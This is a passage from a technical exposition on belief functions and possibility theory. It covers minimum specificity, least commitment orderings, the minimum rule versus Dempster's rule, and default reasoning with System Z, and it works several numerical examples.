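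2. Write x for the mass on {u2}, the only non-empty set inside both {u1,u2} and {u2,u3}. The stated beliefs then require 0.6 − x on {u1,u2} and 0.7 − x on {u2,u3}.
3. The rest goes to U: 1 − x − (0.6 − x) − (0.7 − x) = x − 0.3. No mass can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.
4. Insert these masses into the index: x + (0.6 − x)/2 + (0.7 − x)/2 + (x − 0.3)/3 = 0.55 + x/3. This is lowest when x = 0.3.

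| m({u2}) | m({u1,u2}) | m({u2,u3}) | m(U) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The solution is the top row, with 0.3 on {u2}, 0.3 on {u1,u2} and 0.4 on {u2,u3}. The expert did not state a belief for {u2}, but the two stated beliefs add up to 1.3, so at least 0.3 of the mass must count towards both. Every belief function that fits the data therefore gives {u2} a belief of at least 0.3. The solution gives {u2} exactly 0.3 and gives {u1}, {u3} and {u1,u3} zero belief.

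Yager's index ranks the bottom row as the most specific, even though that row has the most mass on U, because the 0.6 on the single answer u2 outweighs the 0.3 on U.

### How much mass goes to the overlap?

Suppose we know the beliefs a₁ and a₂ of any two sets A₁ and A₂. Dubois and Prade proved in their 1986 paper that the least specific solution puts mass only on A₁, A₂, A₁ ∩ A₂ and U. The reason is step 1 above: we can enlarge any other focal set to one of these four without changing a stated belief. If A₁ and A₂ overlap and neither contains the other, one unknown remains, the mass x on A₁ ∩ A₂. The other masses are

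m(A₁) = a₁ − x, m(A₂) = a₂ − x, m(U) = 1 − a₁ − a₂ + x.

Raising x by a small amount takes that amount from both A₁ and A₂, and adds it to both A₁ ∩ A₂ and U. Per unit of x, the index changes by

D = 1/|A₁ ∩ A₂| + 1/|U| − 1/|A₁| − 1/|A₂|.

If D is positive, the overlap gets the least mass the constraints permit, which is a₁ + a₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If D is negative, the overlap gets the most mass possible, which is the smaller of a₁ and a₂. If D is zero, all permitted values score the same. In the example above, D = 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/3, so the overlap got the minimum.

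D is always positive when A₁ and A₂ together cover the frame, because 1/|A| falls more slowly as A grows. It can be zero or negative only when the frame has answers outside both sets. Take A₁ = {a,b,c} and A₂ = {a,b,d}, again with beliefs 0.6 and 0.7. Then D = 1/2 + 1/|U| − 2/3, which is positive for frames of four or five answers, zero for six, and negative for seven or more. With four answers, 0.3 goes to {a,b}, 0.3 to A₁ and 0.4 to A₂. With eight answers, 0.6 goes to {a,b}, nothing to A₁, 0.1 to A₂ and 0.3 to U. The allocation therefore depends on how many answers the expert did not mention, even when the expert's beliefs stay the same.

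This is because mass on U adds very little specificity when the frame is large. A single mass of 0.6 on {a,b} counts towards both stated beliefs, which frees 0.3 of the mass for U. In a small frame, U is hardly larger than A₁ or A₂, so freeing mass for it does not offset the specificity added by narrowing to {a,b}.

Replacing Yager's index also moves the point at which the sign changes. For nonspecificity, which the principle would maximise, the overlap gets the minimum when |A₁ ∩ A₂| · |U| is smaller than |A₁| · |A₂|, and the maximum when it is larger. Expected cardinality gives the overlap the maximum whenever A₁ and A₂ leave part of the frame uncovered, and is indifferent otherwise. For the same two sets and beliefs, the mass on {a,b} would be:

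| Answers in the frame | Yager's specificity | Nonspecificity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | any value from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | any value from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Moral and de Campos see no fundamental difference between the principles based on different measures of specificity, although they grant that the results may differ. With five answers, the results differ as much as the constraints permit.

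A similar calculation works for three sets. Moral and de Campos take a frame U of five answers in which {u1,u2}, {u1,u3} and {u1,u4} each have a belief of 0.2. Moving a unit of mass from each pair puts one unit on {u1} and two on U, which changes the index by 1 + 2/5 − 3/2 = −0.1. The solution therefore puts as much mass as possible on the overlap, with 0.2 on {u1} and 0.8 on U.

Moral and de Campos object to this result. They argue that an expert who held that belief would have said that Bel({u1}) = 0.2. Their "focusing principle" assumes that people state beliefs about the sets that matter to them, so it keeps the focal sets among the stated ones where possible. It gives 0.2 to each of the three pairs and 0.4 to U. This is more specific (0.38 on Yager's index instead of 0.36), but closer to what the expert said. In the example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7, the stated sets cannot hold the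 mass on their own, so Moral and de Campos would ask the expert for a belief in {u2}, or add the overlap themselves if the expert is unavailable.

They recommend the focusing principle when the expert chose which sets to speak about, and minimum specificity when the questioner chose them. That seems sensible, though it means the right belief function depends on who chose the sets as well as on the numbers.

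### Families closed under intersection

We can replace any focal set B with the intersection of all the known sets that contain it, counting U as known. Each of those sets also contains the replacement, so every stated belief stays the same. The replacement is at least as large as B, so the index does not rise. The least specific solution therefore puts mass only on the known sets and their intersections, as Moral and de Campos proved. Three known sets besides U leave at most eight candidate focal sets, however large the frame is.

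If every non-empty intersection of known sets is itself a known set, we need no optimisation. We start with the smallest known sets and work upwards. The mass of each known set is its belief minus the masses already placed on known sets inside it.

For example, if Bel({u2}) = 0.4 is added to the beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7, then {u2} gets 0.4, {u1,u2} gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, {u2,u3} gets 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and U gets the remaining 0.1. If the expert had said Bel({u2}) = 0.2 instead, the masses would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, leaving −0.1 for U. A negative mass means that no belief function fits the stated beliefs. When the beliefs for some intersections are missing, even checking whether any belief function fits generally requires a linear programme.

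The explicit solution is simplest when the sets are disjoint. Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, suppose that You want to adopt another person's belief but know only two of its values, Bel({a}) = 0.3 and Bel({b,c}) = 0.5. The solution puts 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω, which is the mass assignment from the start of the first section.

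For closed families, the explicit solution gives every set the smallest belief that the data permit, which is a stronger property than a low score. The belief in any set B is at least the total mass that lies inside one or more of the known sets contained in B. The stated beliefs fix this total, so no belief function that fits them can give B less. If B contains two known sets, for instance, the total is the sum of their beliefs minus the belief in their intersection, which is also known. The explicit solution has no other mass inside B, so it gives B exactly this minimum.

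### Hsia's least commitment principle

Yen-Teh Hsia, a colleague of Smets in Brussels, made this property the criterion. His principle of minimum commitment, from a 1990 report, *Characterizing belief with minimum commitment*, and a 1991 conference paper, uses no index. In *Belief and Surprise*, a paper from 1991, Hsia (2013) defines a belief function as minimum committed if it fits the data and gives every set at most as much belief as any other belief function that fits. When there is no mass on the empty set, this comparison is the plausibility ordering of the previous section.

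Hsia was designing a system that questions a user and draws conclusions from the answers. Without such a principle, the system can infer only what holds for every belief function that fits the answers. For example, it can infer that the user's belief in rain, given a party, is at least 0, which is true of every belief. With the principle, the system concludes that the belief is 0. In Hsia's words, it then infers "what the user's belief is and not what the user's belief can be".

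Another example in the paper concerns a broken window. We suspect Tom, Jerry and Pluto equally, but someone else may have done it. Hsia specifies a belief of 0.6 that one of the three is responsible, and a belief of 0 for each smaller group of suspects. Under minimum commitment, we could leave out the zeros, because the single statement Bel({Tom, Jerry, Pluto}) = 0.6 yields a mass of 0.6 on the three boys and 0.4 on the whole frame.

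If a minimum committed belief function exists, it alone has the lowest score on Yager's index, because the index rises whenever any belief rises and none falls. The linear programme for the beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7 therefore gives the same answer as Hsia. But a belief function with the lowest score may not be minimum committed. Hsia admitted that the principle is "not a panacea" because the belief functions that fit may include no minimum.

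Two known sets show when this happens. As before, x is the mass on A₁ ∩ A₂. Raising x raises the belief in A₁ ∩ A₂ but lowers the belief in A₁ ∪ A₂, which is a₁ + a₂ − x. If A₁ and A₂ cover the frame, their union is U, whose belief is always 1, so the smallest x is the least committed. If they do not, no x minimises both beliefs. In the frame of eight answers, x = 0.3 gives {a,b} a belief of 0.3 and {a,b,c,d} a belief of 1, while x = 0.6 gives them 0.6 and 0.7. Neither is less committed than the other, so Hsia's principle gives no answer. Yager's index still chooses x = 0.6, by weighing one belief against the other. The linear programme itself can have several solutions, for example when each of the three pairs in a three-answer frame has a belief of 0.5.

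Moral and de Campos knew of no general algorithm for finding a minimum committed belief function. Linear programming provides a slow one. We minimise the belief in each set separately, under the same constraints, and then compute the masses that these minima imply. If no mass is negative, the minima form the minimum committed belief function; otherwise there isn't one. In the example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7, the minima are 0.6 for {u1,u2}, 0.7 for {u2,u3}, 0.3 for {u2}, and 0 for {u1}, {u3} and {u1,u3}. The resulting masses are 0.3 on {u2}, 0.3 on {u1,u2}, 0.4 on {u2,u3} and 0 on U, as before.

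Authors disagree about who introduced the principle. Moral and de Campos attribute it to Hsia's 1990 report, while *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) attributes it to a 1988 chapter by Smets, who made it central to the transferable belief model. The ordering behind it is older, and Klawonn and Smets trace it to 1986 papers by Yager and by Dubois and Prade.

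## What does the principle give when evidence is described by possibility measures?

A set of stated beliefs may have no least committed solution among belief functions, but it does have one if the solution must be a possibility measure.

Suppose an expert is certain, at least to degree α, that the answer lies in A. In possibility theory this means N(A) ≥ α. Since N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), no answer outside A can have a possibility above 1 − α, while answers inside A remain unrestricted. Each statement therefore puts a ceiling on certain answers, and the ceiling on one answer doesn't depend on the possibility of any other. The least specific distribution raises every answer to its lowest ceiling:

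π(ω) = min (1 − αᵢ), over the sets Aᵢ that exclude ω,

with π(ω) = 1 if no set excludes ω. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, use this formula in possibilistic logic, where each statement carries a degree of certainty.

There is also a more general reason why the solution is unique. If two distributions fit the statements, so does their maximum, which gives each answer the larger of its two degrees. The possibility of a set under the maximum is the larger of its two possibilities, so if both distributions respect a ceiling on Π(not A), the maximum does too. The maximum is also no more specific than either distribution. The same holds if the expert's certainty is exactly α, or at most α, provided that at least one distribution fits.

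### The same two statements again

In the previous section, the expert had a belief of 0.6 in {u1,u2} and 0.7 in {u2,u3}. If these are read as degrees of certainty, the first limits the possibility of u3 to 0.4 and the second limits the possibility of u1 to 0.3. Neither limits u2, so the least specific distribution is π = (0.3, 1, 0.4). The corresponding masses are 0.6 on {u2}, 0.1 on {u2,u3} and 0.3 on U.

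These masses are the bottom row of the earlier table. They give u2 a belief of 0.6, the most that the two statements permit, whereas the linear programme gave it 0.3, the least. A necessity measure must give u2 0.6, because N(A ∩ B) is always the smaller of N(A) and N(B).

The two solutions have the same contour function, but the linear programme's solution is less committed by plausibility, while the possibility measure is less committed by commonality than every other belief function that fits. The commonality of a set can't exceed the plausibility of any of its members, because a focal set that contains the set also contains each member. The statements cap the plausibilities of the individual elements at 0.3, 1 and 0.4, so a set's commonality is at most the lowest cap among its members. The possibility measure is consonant, so its commonality for a set equals the lowest possibility in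 the set, which is this limit.

So the result depends on accepting either the commonality ordering or the restriction to possibility measures. The restriction is reasonable if both statements summarise one coherent body of evidence that supports u2. If the statements come from unrelated evidence, a belief of 0.6 in u2 is hard to defend as cautious.

The formula also gives a result when the statements contradict each other. Suppose the second statement instead gives {u3} a certainty of 0.7. Then π = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so no answer is fully possible. Dubois and Prade call the shortfall, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the degree of inconsistency. They keep only the conclusions whose certainty exceeds it, so they keep {u3}, which has certainty 0.7, and drop {u1,u2}, which has certainty 0.6.

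### Learning that an answer is false

Possibility theory also uses the principle to define conditioning. In *Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference*, a paper dating from 1996, Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013) treat possibility degrees only as a ranking, so one can't be divided by another. They require that Π(A ∩ B) = min(Π(B | A), Π(A)). Several values of Π(B | A) may satisfy this, and they follow the principle by taking the greatest.

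Suppose π = (0.3, 1, 0.4) and we learn that u2 is false. The remaining answers have a joint possibility of 0.4, so the new possibility x of each must satisfy min(x, 0.4) = its old possibility. For u1, min(x, 0.4) = 0.3 has only the solution x = 0.3. For u3, min(x, 0.4) = 0.4 allows any x from 0.4 up, and the principle gives the largest, 1. The new distribution is (0.3, 0, 1). Dempster's rule would divide by 0.4 and raise the plausibility of u1 to 0.75, while this ordinal version leaves it at 0.3.

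### Combining two distributions

A second source's possibility distribution is a second set of ceilings. A distribution that respects both sources can't exceed either of them at any answer, so the least specific one is

π(x) = min(π₁(x), π₂(x)).

The formula for certainty statements is a case of this rule, with one distribution for each statement.

The distributions π₁ = (1, 0.7, 0.2) and π₂ = (1, 0.4, 0.5) over (a, b, c) have the pointwise minimum (1, 0.4, 0.2). Multiplying the degrees, as the conjunctive rule does with contour functions, would give (1, 0.28, 0.1). Unlike multiplication, the minimum leaves a distribution unchanged when a source repeats itself.

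We can also describe the minimum rule in terms of masses. Destercke and Dubois slice both distributions at the same levels and intersect the slices:

| Level | Set under π₁ | Set under π₂ | Intersection | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | {a,b} | Ω | {a,b} | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | {a,b} | {a,c} | {a} | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | {a,b} | {a} | {a} | 0.2 |
| 0.7 to 1 | {a} | {a} | {a} | 0.3 |

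The result has mass 0.6 on {a}, 0.2 on {a,b} and 0.2 on Ω, which are the masses of the possibility distribution (1, 0.4, 0.2). The rule pairs the largest focal set of one source with the largest of the other, and the smallest with the smallest, which implies a strong dependence between the sources.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, proved that the minimum of two possibility distributions is still the least committed combination by the commonality ordering when the result may be any belief function. A specialisation of both sources has, on every set, a commonality no higher than either source's. For nested evidence, the smaller of the two sources' commonalities on each set is the commonality of the minimum.

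Their theorem also states that the minimum is the unique least committed result under specialisation. This part is wrong. The proof compares only commonalities, and Destercke and Dubois later gave a counterexample. One source assigns mass 0.5 to each of {v0,v1,v2} and {v0,v1,v2,v3}, and the other assigns 0.5 to each of {v2,v3} and {v1,v2,v3,v4}. Intersecting the smaller sets with each other and the larger sets with each other gives 0.5 on each of {v2} and {v1,v2,v3}, which is the result of the minimum rule. Intersecting each smaller set with the other source's larger set gives 0.5 on each of {v1,v2} and {v2,v3}. These two results are m₁ and m₂ from the section on orderings, and neither is a specialisation of the other.

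The crosswise result is less committed than the minimum when commitment is compared by plausibility. Anyone who interprets possibility measures as families of probability distributions therefore has a reason to reject the minimum rule. Under that interpretation, the natural way to combine two measures is to keep the distributions that belong to both families, but *A geometric and game-theoretic study* points out that the resulting family need not correspond to a possibility measure. Extending the minimum rule to all belief functions is even harder, and is related to the problem of sources that share evidence.

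### Birds, penguins and default rules

People often reason with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Benferhat and colleagues read the rule "generally, if α then β" as

Π(α and β) > Π(α and not β).

The most normal situation in which α holds is then one in which β also holds. Many rankings of situations satisfy a given set of rules. As before, if the inequality holds in two rankings, it also holds in their maximum, so there is one least specific ranking, in which every situation is as normal as the rules allow. This ranking sorts situations into layers instead of assigning them numbers, because a strict inequality sets no highest permitted value.

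Take three rules: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. We can build the ranking from the top.

1. Put every situation that breaks no rule in the first layer. This layer contains flying birds, while birds that don't fly will be lower, so the rule "birds fly" is satisfied and we can set it aside.
2. Put every remaining situation that breaks neither penguin rule in the second layer. Both penguin rules are now satisfied.
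3. Put the rest in the third layer.

| Layer | Situations |
|---|---|
| 1 (most normal) | Flying birds that aren't penguins; anything that is neither a bird nor a penguin |
| 2 | Birds that aren't penguins and don't fly; penguins that are birds and don't fly |
| 3 | Penguins that fly; penguins that aren't birds |

If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the most normal situations are in layer 1, where Tweety flies. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the most normal situations are in layer 2, where Tweety doesn't fly.

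The computer scientist Judea Pearl reached the same ranking in 1990 with System Z, which starts from the rules. A set of rules tolerates a rule if there is a situation where that rule applies and holds and none of the others is broken. A flying bird that isn't a penguin shows that the set tolerates "birds fly". The set doesn't tolerate either penguin rule, since any penguin breaks at least one rule. System Z gives tolerated rules the lowest priority, sets them aside and repeats the test on the rest. Dubois and Prade report that the two orderings of rules are the same, and that both yield the "rational closure" that Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor had defined by logical postulates.

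*Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* derives the ranking in a third way, using belief functions whose masses are all close to 0 or 1. It assigns almost all the mass to the situations that obey every rule, almost all of the remainder to those that obey the two penguin rules, and the rest to the whole frame. With masses of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, the three layers have plausibilities of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Conditioning on "penguin" by Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.0001/0.01 = 0.99 that the animal doesn't fly.

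The unequal weights matter. Dubois and Prade give "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" the same mass a, treat "penguins are birds" as certain, and combine everything by Dempster's rule. The beliefs that a penguin flies and that it doesn't are then equal, at a/(1 + a), or about 0.47 when a = 0.9.

In this literature, "specificity" also has an unrelated meaning, the requirement that a rule about a narrower class, such as penguins, override a rule about a wider one, such as birds. The least specific ranking meets this requirement automatically, because every situation with a penguin breaks some rule and so can't be in the first layer.

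### Bolder conclusions from a less informative ranking

An alternative is to accept only the conclusions that hold in every ranking that fits the rules, which is safe but weak. Given only the rule that birds fly, we couldn't conclude that red birds fly, because one ranking that fits the rule puts flying birds that aren't red first and red birds that don't fly second. The least specific ranking puts all flying birds, red or not, in the top layer, so we can conclude that red birds fly.

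The least informative ranking therefore supports more conclusions than accepting only what holds in all rankings. As with Hsia's question-answering system, choosing one belief state adds an assumption, in this case that nothing is abnormal unless a rule makes it so.

The assumption sometimes yields too few conclusions. If we include the rule that birds have legs, we still can't conclude from the ranking that penguins have them, because a penguin is already an abnormal bird and sits in the second layer with or without legs. *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013) traces the same failure in System Z⁺, a version of Pearl's system with rules of different strengths, to its assumption of maximal ignorance.

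Benferhat and colleagues solve the problem by adding information. Assuming that, among birds, having legs is independent of being a penguin amounts to adding the rule "birds that are penguins have legs". *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* instead gives each rule its own small degree of doubt and combines the rules by Dempster's rule. A flightless penguin without legs then breaks two rules and one with legs breaks only one, so the method concludes that penguins have legs. But the method also counts arguments, so it concludes that a Republican who is both a Quaker and an ecologist is a pacifist, because two rules favour pacifism and one opposes it.

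The assumption can also lead to unwarranted conclusions. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't. For someone who is both, like Richard Nixon, the least specific ranking doesn't settle whether they are a pacifist, which seems right. Now add that all Quakers are Americans, that Americans normally like baseball, and that no Quaker does. Every Quaker is now an abnormal American, which gives the rule about Quaker pacifism priority over the rule about Republicans. The ranking then implies that Republican Quakers are pacifists, even though the added information about baseball is irrelevant to pacifism.

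Benferhat and colleagues attribute these results to missing knowledge about independence, not to the choice of a single ranking. This explanation fits the legs example well, but in the Quaker example it requires an expert to notice the bad conclusion and repair the rules.

### Possibility from betting rates

We can also use the principle to work backwards from Smets's betting probabilities to a belief function. Suppose someone would bet on a, b and c at the rates p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Many belief functions lead to these rates, because sharing a set's mass equally among its elements discards the difference between ignorance and known chances. Dubois and colleagues ask which one to attribute to the bettor if we know nothing else.

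Their answer uses the commonality ordering. With the answers in order of decreasing probability, pₙ₊₁ = 0 and Aᵢ the set of the first i answers, the least committed belief function has the masses

m(Aᵢ) = i · (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁).

This gives masses of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 on {a}, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 on {a,b} and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on Ω. The focal sets are nested, so the result is a possibility measure, with distribution π = (1, 0.8, 0.6).

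To see why, consider any belief function that leads to these rates and has no mass on the empty set. The plausibility of b is the total mass of the focal sets that contain b, and each of these sets divides its mass equally among its members. The shares that go to b total 0.3. From the same sets, a receives at most as much as b, and c receives at most its whole rate of 0.2. The plausibility of b is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Similar sums give limits of 1 for a and 0.6 for c. As before, a nested assignment that reaches all three limits has the highest possible commonality for every set.

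It also has the largest expected cardinality, 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2008) developed the result in *A definition of subjective possibility*, which presents it as a way to interpret possibility degrees in terms of bets.

The plausibility ordering gives no such answer. The possibility measure assigns belief 0.2 to a and 0.4 to {a,b}. Masses of 0.6 on {a,b} and 0.4 on {a,c} lead to the same betting rates, but assign belief 0 to a and 0.6 to {a,b}. No belief function with these rates assigns belief 0 to a and 0.4 to {a,b}.

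Two people's betting rates can be combined by converting each set to a possibility distribution and taking the pointwise minimum. If the second person's rates are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the two distributions are (1, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8, 1), and their minimum is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6). The best bet is then b, each person's second choice, at a rate of 0.5. Averaging the two sets of rates would have made b the worst bet.

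Someone who bets at a rate of 1/6 on each face of a die may know nothing about the die or may know that it is fair. The least committed belief function is vacuous in both cases, so the method assumes ignorance even when the person knows the die is fair. This is sensible if we have only the bets, but it leaves out useful information if we can also ask what the person knows about the die.

### Possibility from a known probability

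Suppose that p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) comes from a long series of observations, and we want a possibility measure that approximates it. The measure must give every set A at least its probability, so Π(A) ≥ P(A). The distributions (1, 0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0.5, 0.2) both do this, and the second is more specific.

Dubois and colleagues argue that we should choose the most specific distribution when p represents frequencies from enough observations. These frequencies contain all the information there is, and a possibility measure can only lose some of it by replacing exact probabilities with bounds, so we should lose as little as we can. Betting rates, by contrast, reveal only part of what the bettor believes, so we should avoid inferring more from them than they show.

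Each answer's degree is the total probability of the answers that are no more probable than it is:

π(x) = Σ p(y), over the answers y with p(y) ≤ p(x).

For a, this is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1; for b, it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5; and for c, it is 0.2.

| | Least committed for the betting rates | Most specific upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| π | (1, 0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Masses on {a}, {a,b}, Ω | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
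| Possible range for P(a) | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Betting probabilities | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.717, 0.217, 0.067) |

Maximum specificity doesn't give a unique solution as easily as minimum specificity does. For example, (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.3, 0.5) both bound p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and neither is more specific than the other. Taking the smaller degree for each answer gives (1, 0.3, 0.2), which fails because {b,c} has a probability of 0.5 but would have a possibility of only 0.3. The solution becomes unique if we also require π to rank the answers in the same order as p. Then b must be at least as possible as c, so b needs a possibility of at least 0.5. Dubois and colleagues require answers with equal probabilities to have equal possibilities.

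If two sets of observations of unknown size concern the same phenomenon, the pooled frequencies could be any weighted average of the two sets' frequencies. Taking the larger of the two possibility degrees for each answer covers all these averages. This scheme therefore uses the minimum rule to combine beliefs and the maximum rule to pool statistics of unknown weight.

The literature doesn't always use the names consistently. *Π-NeSy* (2025), which converts the output probabilities of neural networks into possibility distributions, uses both conversions and attributes the second to the "minimum specificity principle", although that conversion selects the most specific distribution. It also describes the second conversion as irreversible, while Dubois and colleagues state that the probability can be recovered. Each claim is partly right. The probability can be recovered from a distribution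 that the conversion produced, as when the differences in (1, 0.5, 0.2) return 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But no probability distribution leads to (1, 0.9, 0.1), because the differences would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which would make the second outcome more probable than the first. Under the first conversion, every possibility distribution with a highest degree of 1 comes from some set of betting rates.

### Use in statistical inference

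For a normal distribution, the most specific possibility distribution assigns 1 to the centre, about 0.32 to points one standard deviation away and 0.05 to points 1.96 standard deviations away. The values with a possibility above 0.05 form the 95% interval. Dubois and colleagues see the possibility distribution as a way of keeping the intervals for all levels, so nobody has to choose 95% in advance.

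The statistician Ryan Martin bases a general method of inference on this conversion. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) notes that the calculation resembles that of a p-value, because the possibility of x is the chance that a random draw is no more probable than x. Martin interprets the result as the possibility measure with the smallest family of compatible distributions that still contains the original distribution.

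For example, suppose a coin lands heads four times in five tosses, and we want the possibility that it is fair. For each number of heads, we divide the probability of that result under a fair coin by its probability under the best-fitting coin. The ratio is about 0.90 for two or three heads, 0.38 for one or four, and 0.03 for none or five. The possibility that the coin is fair is the chance that a fair coin gives a ratio no higher than the observed 0.38, which is (1 + 5 + 5 + 1)/32 = 0.375. A coin with an 80% chance of heads fits the observed result best and has a possibility of 1.

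By construction, the true value gets a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of repeated experiments, and likewise for any other level. The method needs no prior probabilities for the coin's bias. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) applies it to Laplace's problem of predicting the next case from past ones. *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections* (2026) relates such models to fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's attempt to derive probabilities for unknown quantities without priors.

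## Does the principle lead to Dempster's rule?

For two possibility distributions, the principle of minimum specificity led to the minimum rule, which implies a strong dependence between the sources. Dempster's rule instead multiplies the masses, as if the sources were independent. Both rules belong to the same family, so we can ask which member the principle selects.

### Joint mass assignments

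Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, describe the family as a procedure with two steps:

1. Choose a joint mass assignment m(B,C), which distributes one unit of belief over pairs of focal sets, one from each source. Its marginals must be the two sources' masses: the sum of m(B,C) over all C is m₁(B), and the sum over all B is m₂(C).
2. Move each joint mass to the intersection of its pair, so that m₁₂(A) = Σ m(B,C), over the pairs with B ∩ C = A.

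In Shafer's comparison with coded messages, m(B,C) is the chance that the first message means B and the second means C. The marginals m₁ and m₂ give how often each sender picks each code, but not whether one sender's choice depends on the other's. Dempster's rule sets m(B,C) = m₁(B) · m₂(C), which is right if the senders pick independently.

The result of step 2 is always a specialisation of both sources, but a common specialisation may narrow the evidence further than the intersections require. We can ignore such cases when applying the principle. If an assignment specialises both sources, each part of its mass on a set A came from some focal set B of the first source and some focal set C of the second. Giving that part to the pair (B,C) yields a joint mass assignment. Since A lies inside B ∩ C, applying step 2 to this joint assignment gives a result that is at most as committed.

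If one source is certain of a set B, step 1 allows only one assignment of joint masses. Every pair must include B, so the mass of each focal set A of the other source moves to A ∩ B, and all rules in the family agree on conditioning. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, notes that this is the only case in which the marginals determine the joint masses. If each source has at least two focal sets, we can start from the products, add a small amount to the pairs (B₁,C₁) and (B₂,C₂), and subtract it from (B₁,C₂) and (B₂,C₁) without changing the marginals. Klawonn and Smets derive conditioning from least commitment and then reach the general rule through commutativity, the requirement that the order of the sources not matter.

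### Two sources and one free number

Let U = {u1, u2, u3}. One source puts 0.6 on {u1,u2} and 0.4 on U, and another puts 0.7 on {u2,u3} and 0.3 on U. Write x for the joint mass on the pair ({u1,u2}, {u2,u3}). The marginals then determine the other three joint masses:

| | {u2,u3}: 0.7 | U: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| {u1,u2}: 0.6 | x | 0.6 − x |
| U: 0.4 | 0.7 − x | x − 0.3 |

No joint mass can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The four pairs have four different intersections, so x is also the mass on {u2} after combination. These masses are the same as in the linear programme for an expert with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7, but x can now be interpreted as the chance that both messages are informative together. At x = 0.3 this happens as rarely as possible, and at x = 0.6 the second source is informative whenever the first is.

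| x | {u2} | {u1,u2} | {u2,u3} | U | Yager's index | Nonspecificity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| 0.42 (Dempster's rule) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 (minimum rule) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.7 |

The plausibility ordering selects x = 0.3, as it did for the expert's stated beliefs, because only the belief in {u2} depends on x. Yager's index is lowest and nonspecificity is highest at x = 0.3, so both measures give the same choice. Cattaneo recommends the joint assignment with the highest nonspecificity among those with the least conflict, and would therefore also choose x = 0.3.

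The commonality ordering selects x = 0.6, because the commonalities of {u1,u3} and U are both x − 0.3 and no other commonality depends on x. Specialisation ranks none of the results, because the plausibility and commonality orderings rank any two of them in opposite ways. The contour function is (0.3, 1, 0.4) for every x, so all the results are equal under the contour ordering and have the same expected cardinality. In *Cautious Conjunctive Merging of Belief Functions*, Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2007) proposed choosing the combination with the largest expected cardinality, which recovers the minimum rule for possibility distributions. They also discussed how well this criterion discriminates between combinations.

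None of these criteria selects Dempster's value of 0.42, and for the three indices this does not depend on the particular numbers. Each index is a weighted sum of masses, so it changes at a constant rate as x rises and is best at one end of the range, unless it never changes. The argument extends to sources with more focal sets. Dempster's rule gives every pair of focal sets a positive joint mass, so we can shift mass in either direction. If a shift in one direction makes the index worse, the opposite shift makes it better. An index of this kind can therefore rate Dempster's rule as best only when it rates every joint assignment as equally good.

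Dempster's rule has one advantage over the indices. If we add to the frame two answers that neither source mentions, nonspecificity and expected cardinality both switch to x = 0.6, while Yager's index stays at x = 0.3. The plausibility ordering no longer selects anything. Dempster's rule gives 0.42 in either frame, because its products don't depend on the number of answers.

The principle conflicts more clearly with Dempster's rule when both sources support the same set. Suppose the first source puts 0.6 on {u1,u2} and the second puts 0.7 on it, with the rest on U. Three of the four pairs of sets intersect in {u1,u2}, so the result has x − 0.3 on U and everything else on {u1,u2}, where x is the joint mass on the pair ({u1,u2}, {u1,u2}). All the possible results are nested, so x = 0.6 is the least committed under all five orderings. It gives {u1,u2} a belief of 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule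 gives 0.88. The principle alone therefore excludes Dempster's rule here, and getting 0.88 requires a further premise.

### When joint masses depend only on the two masses

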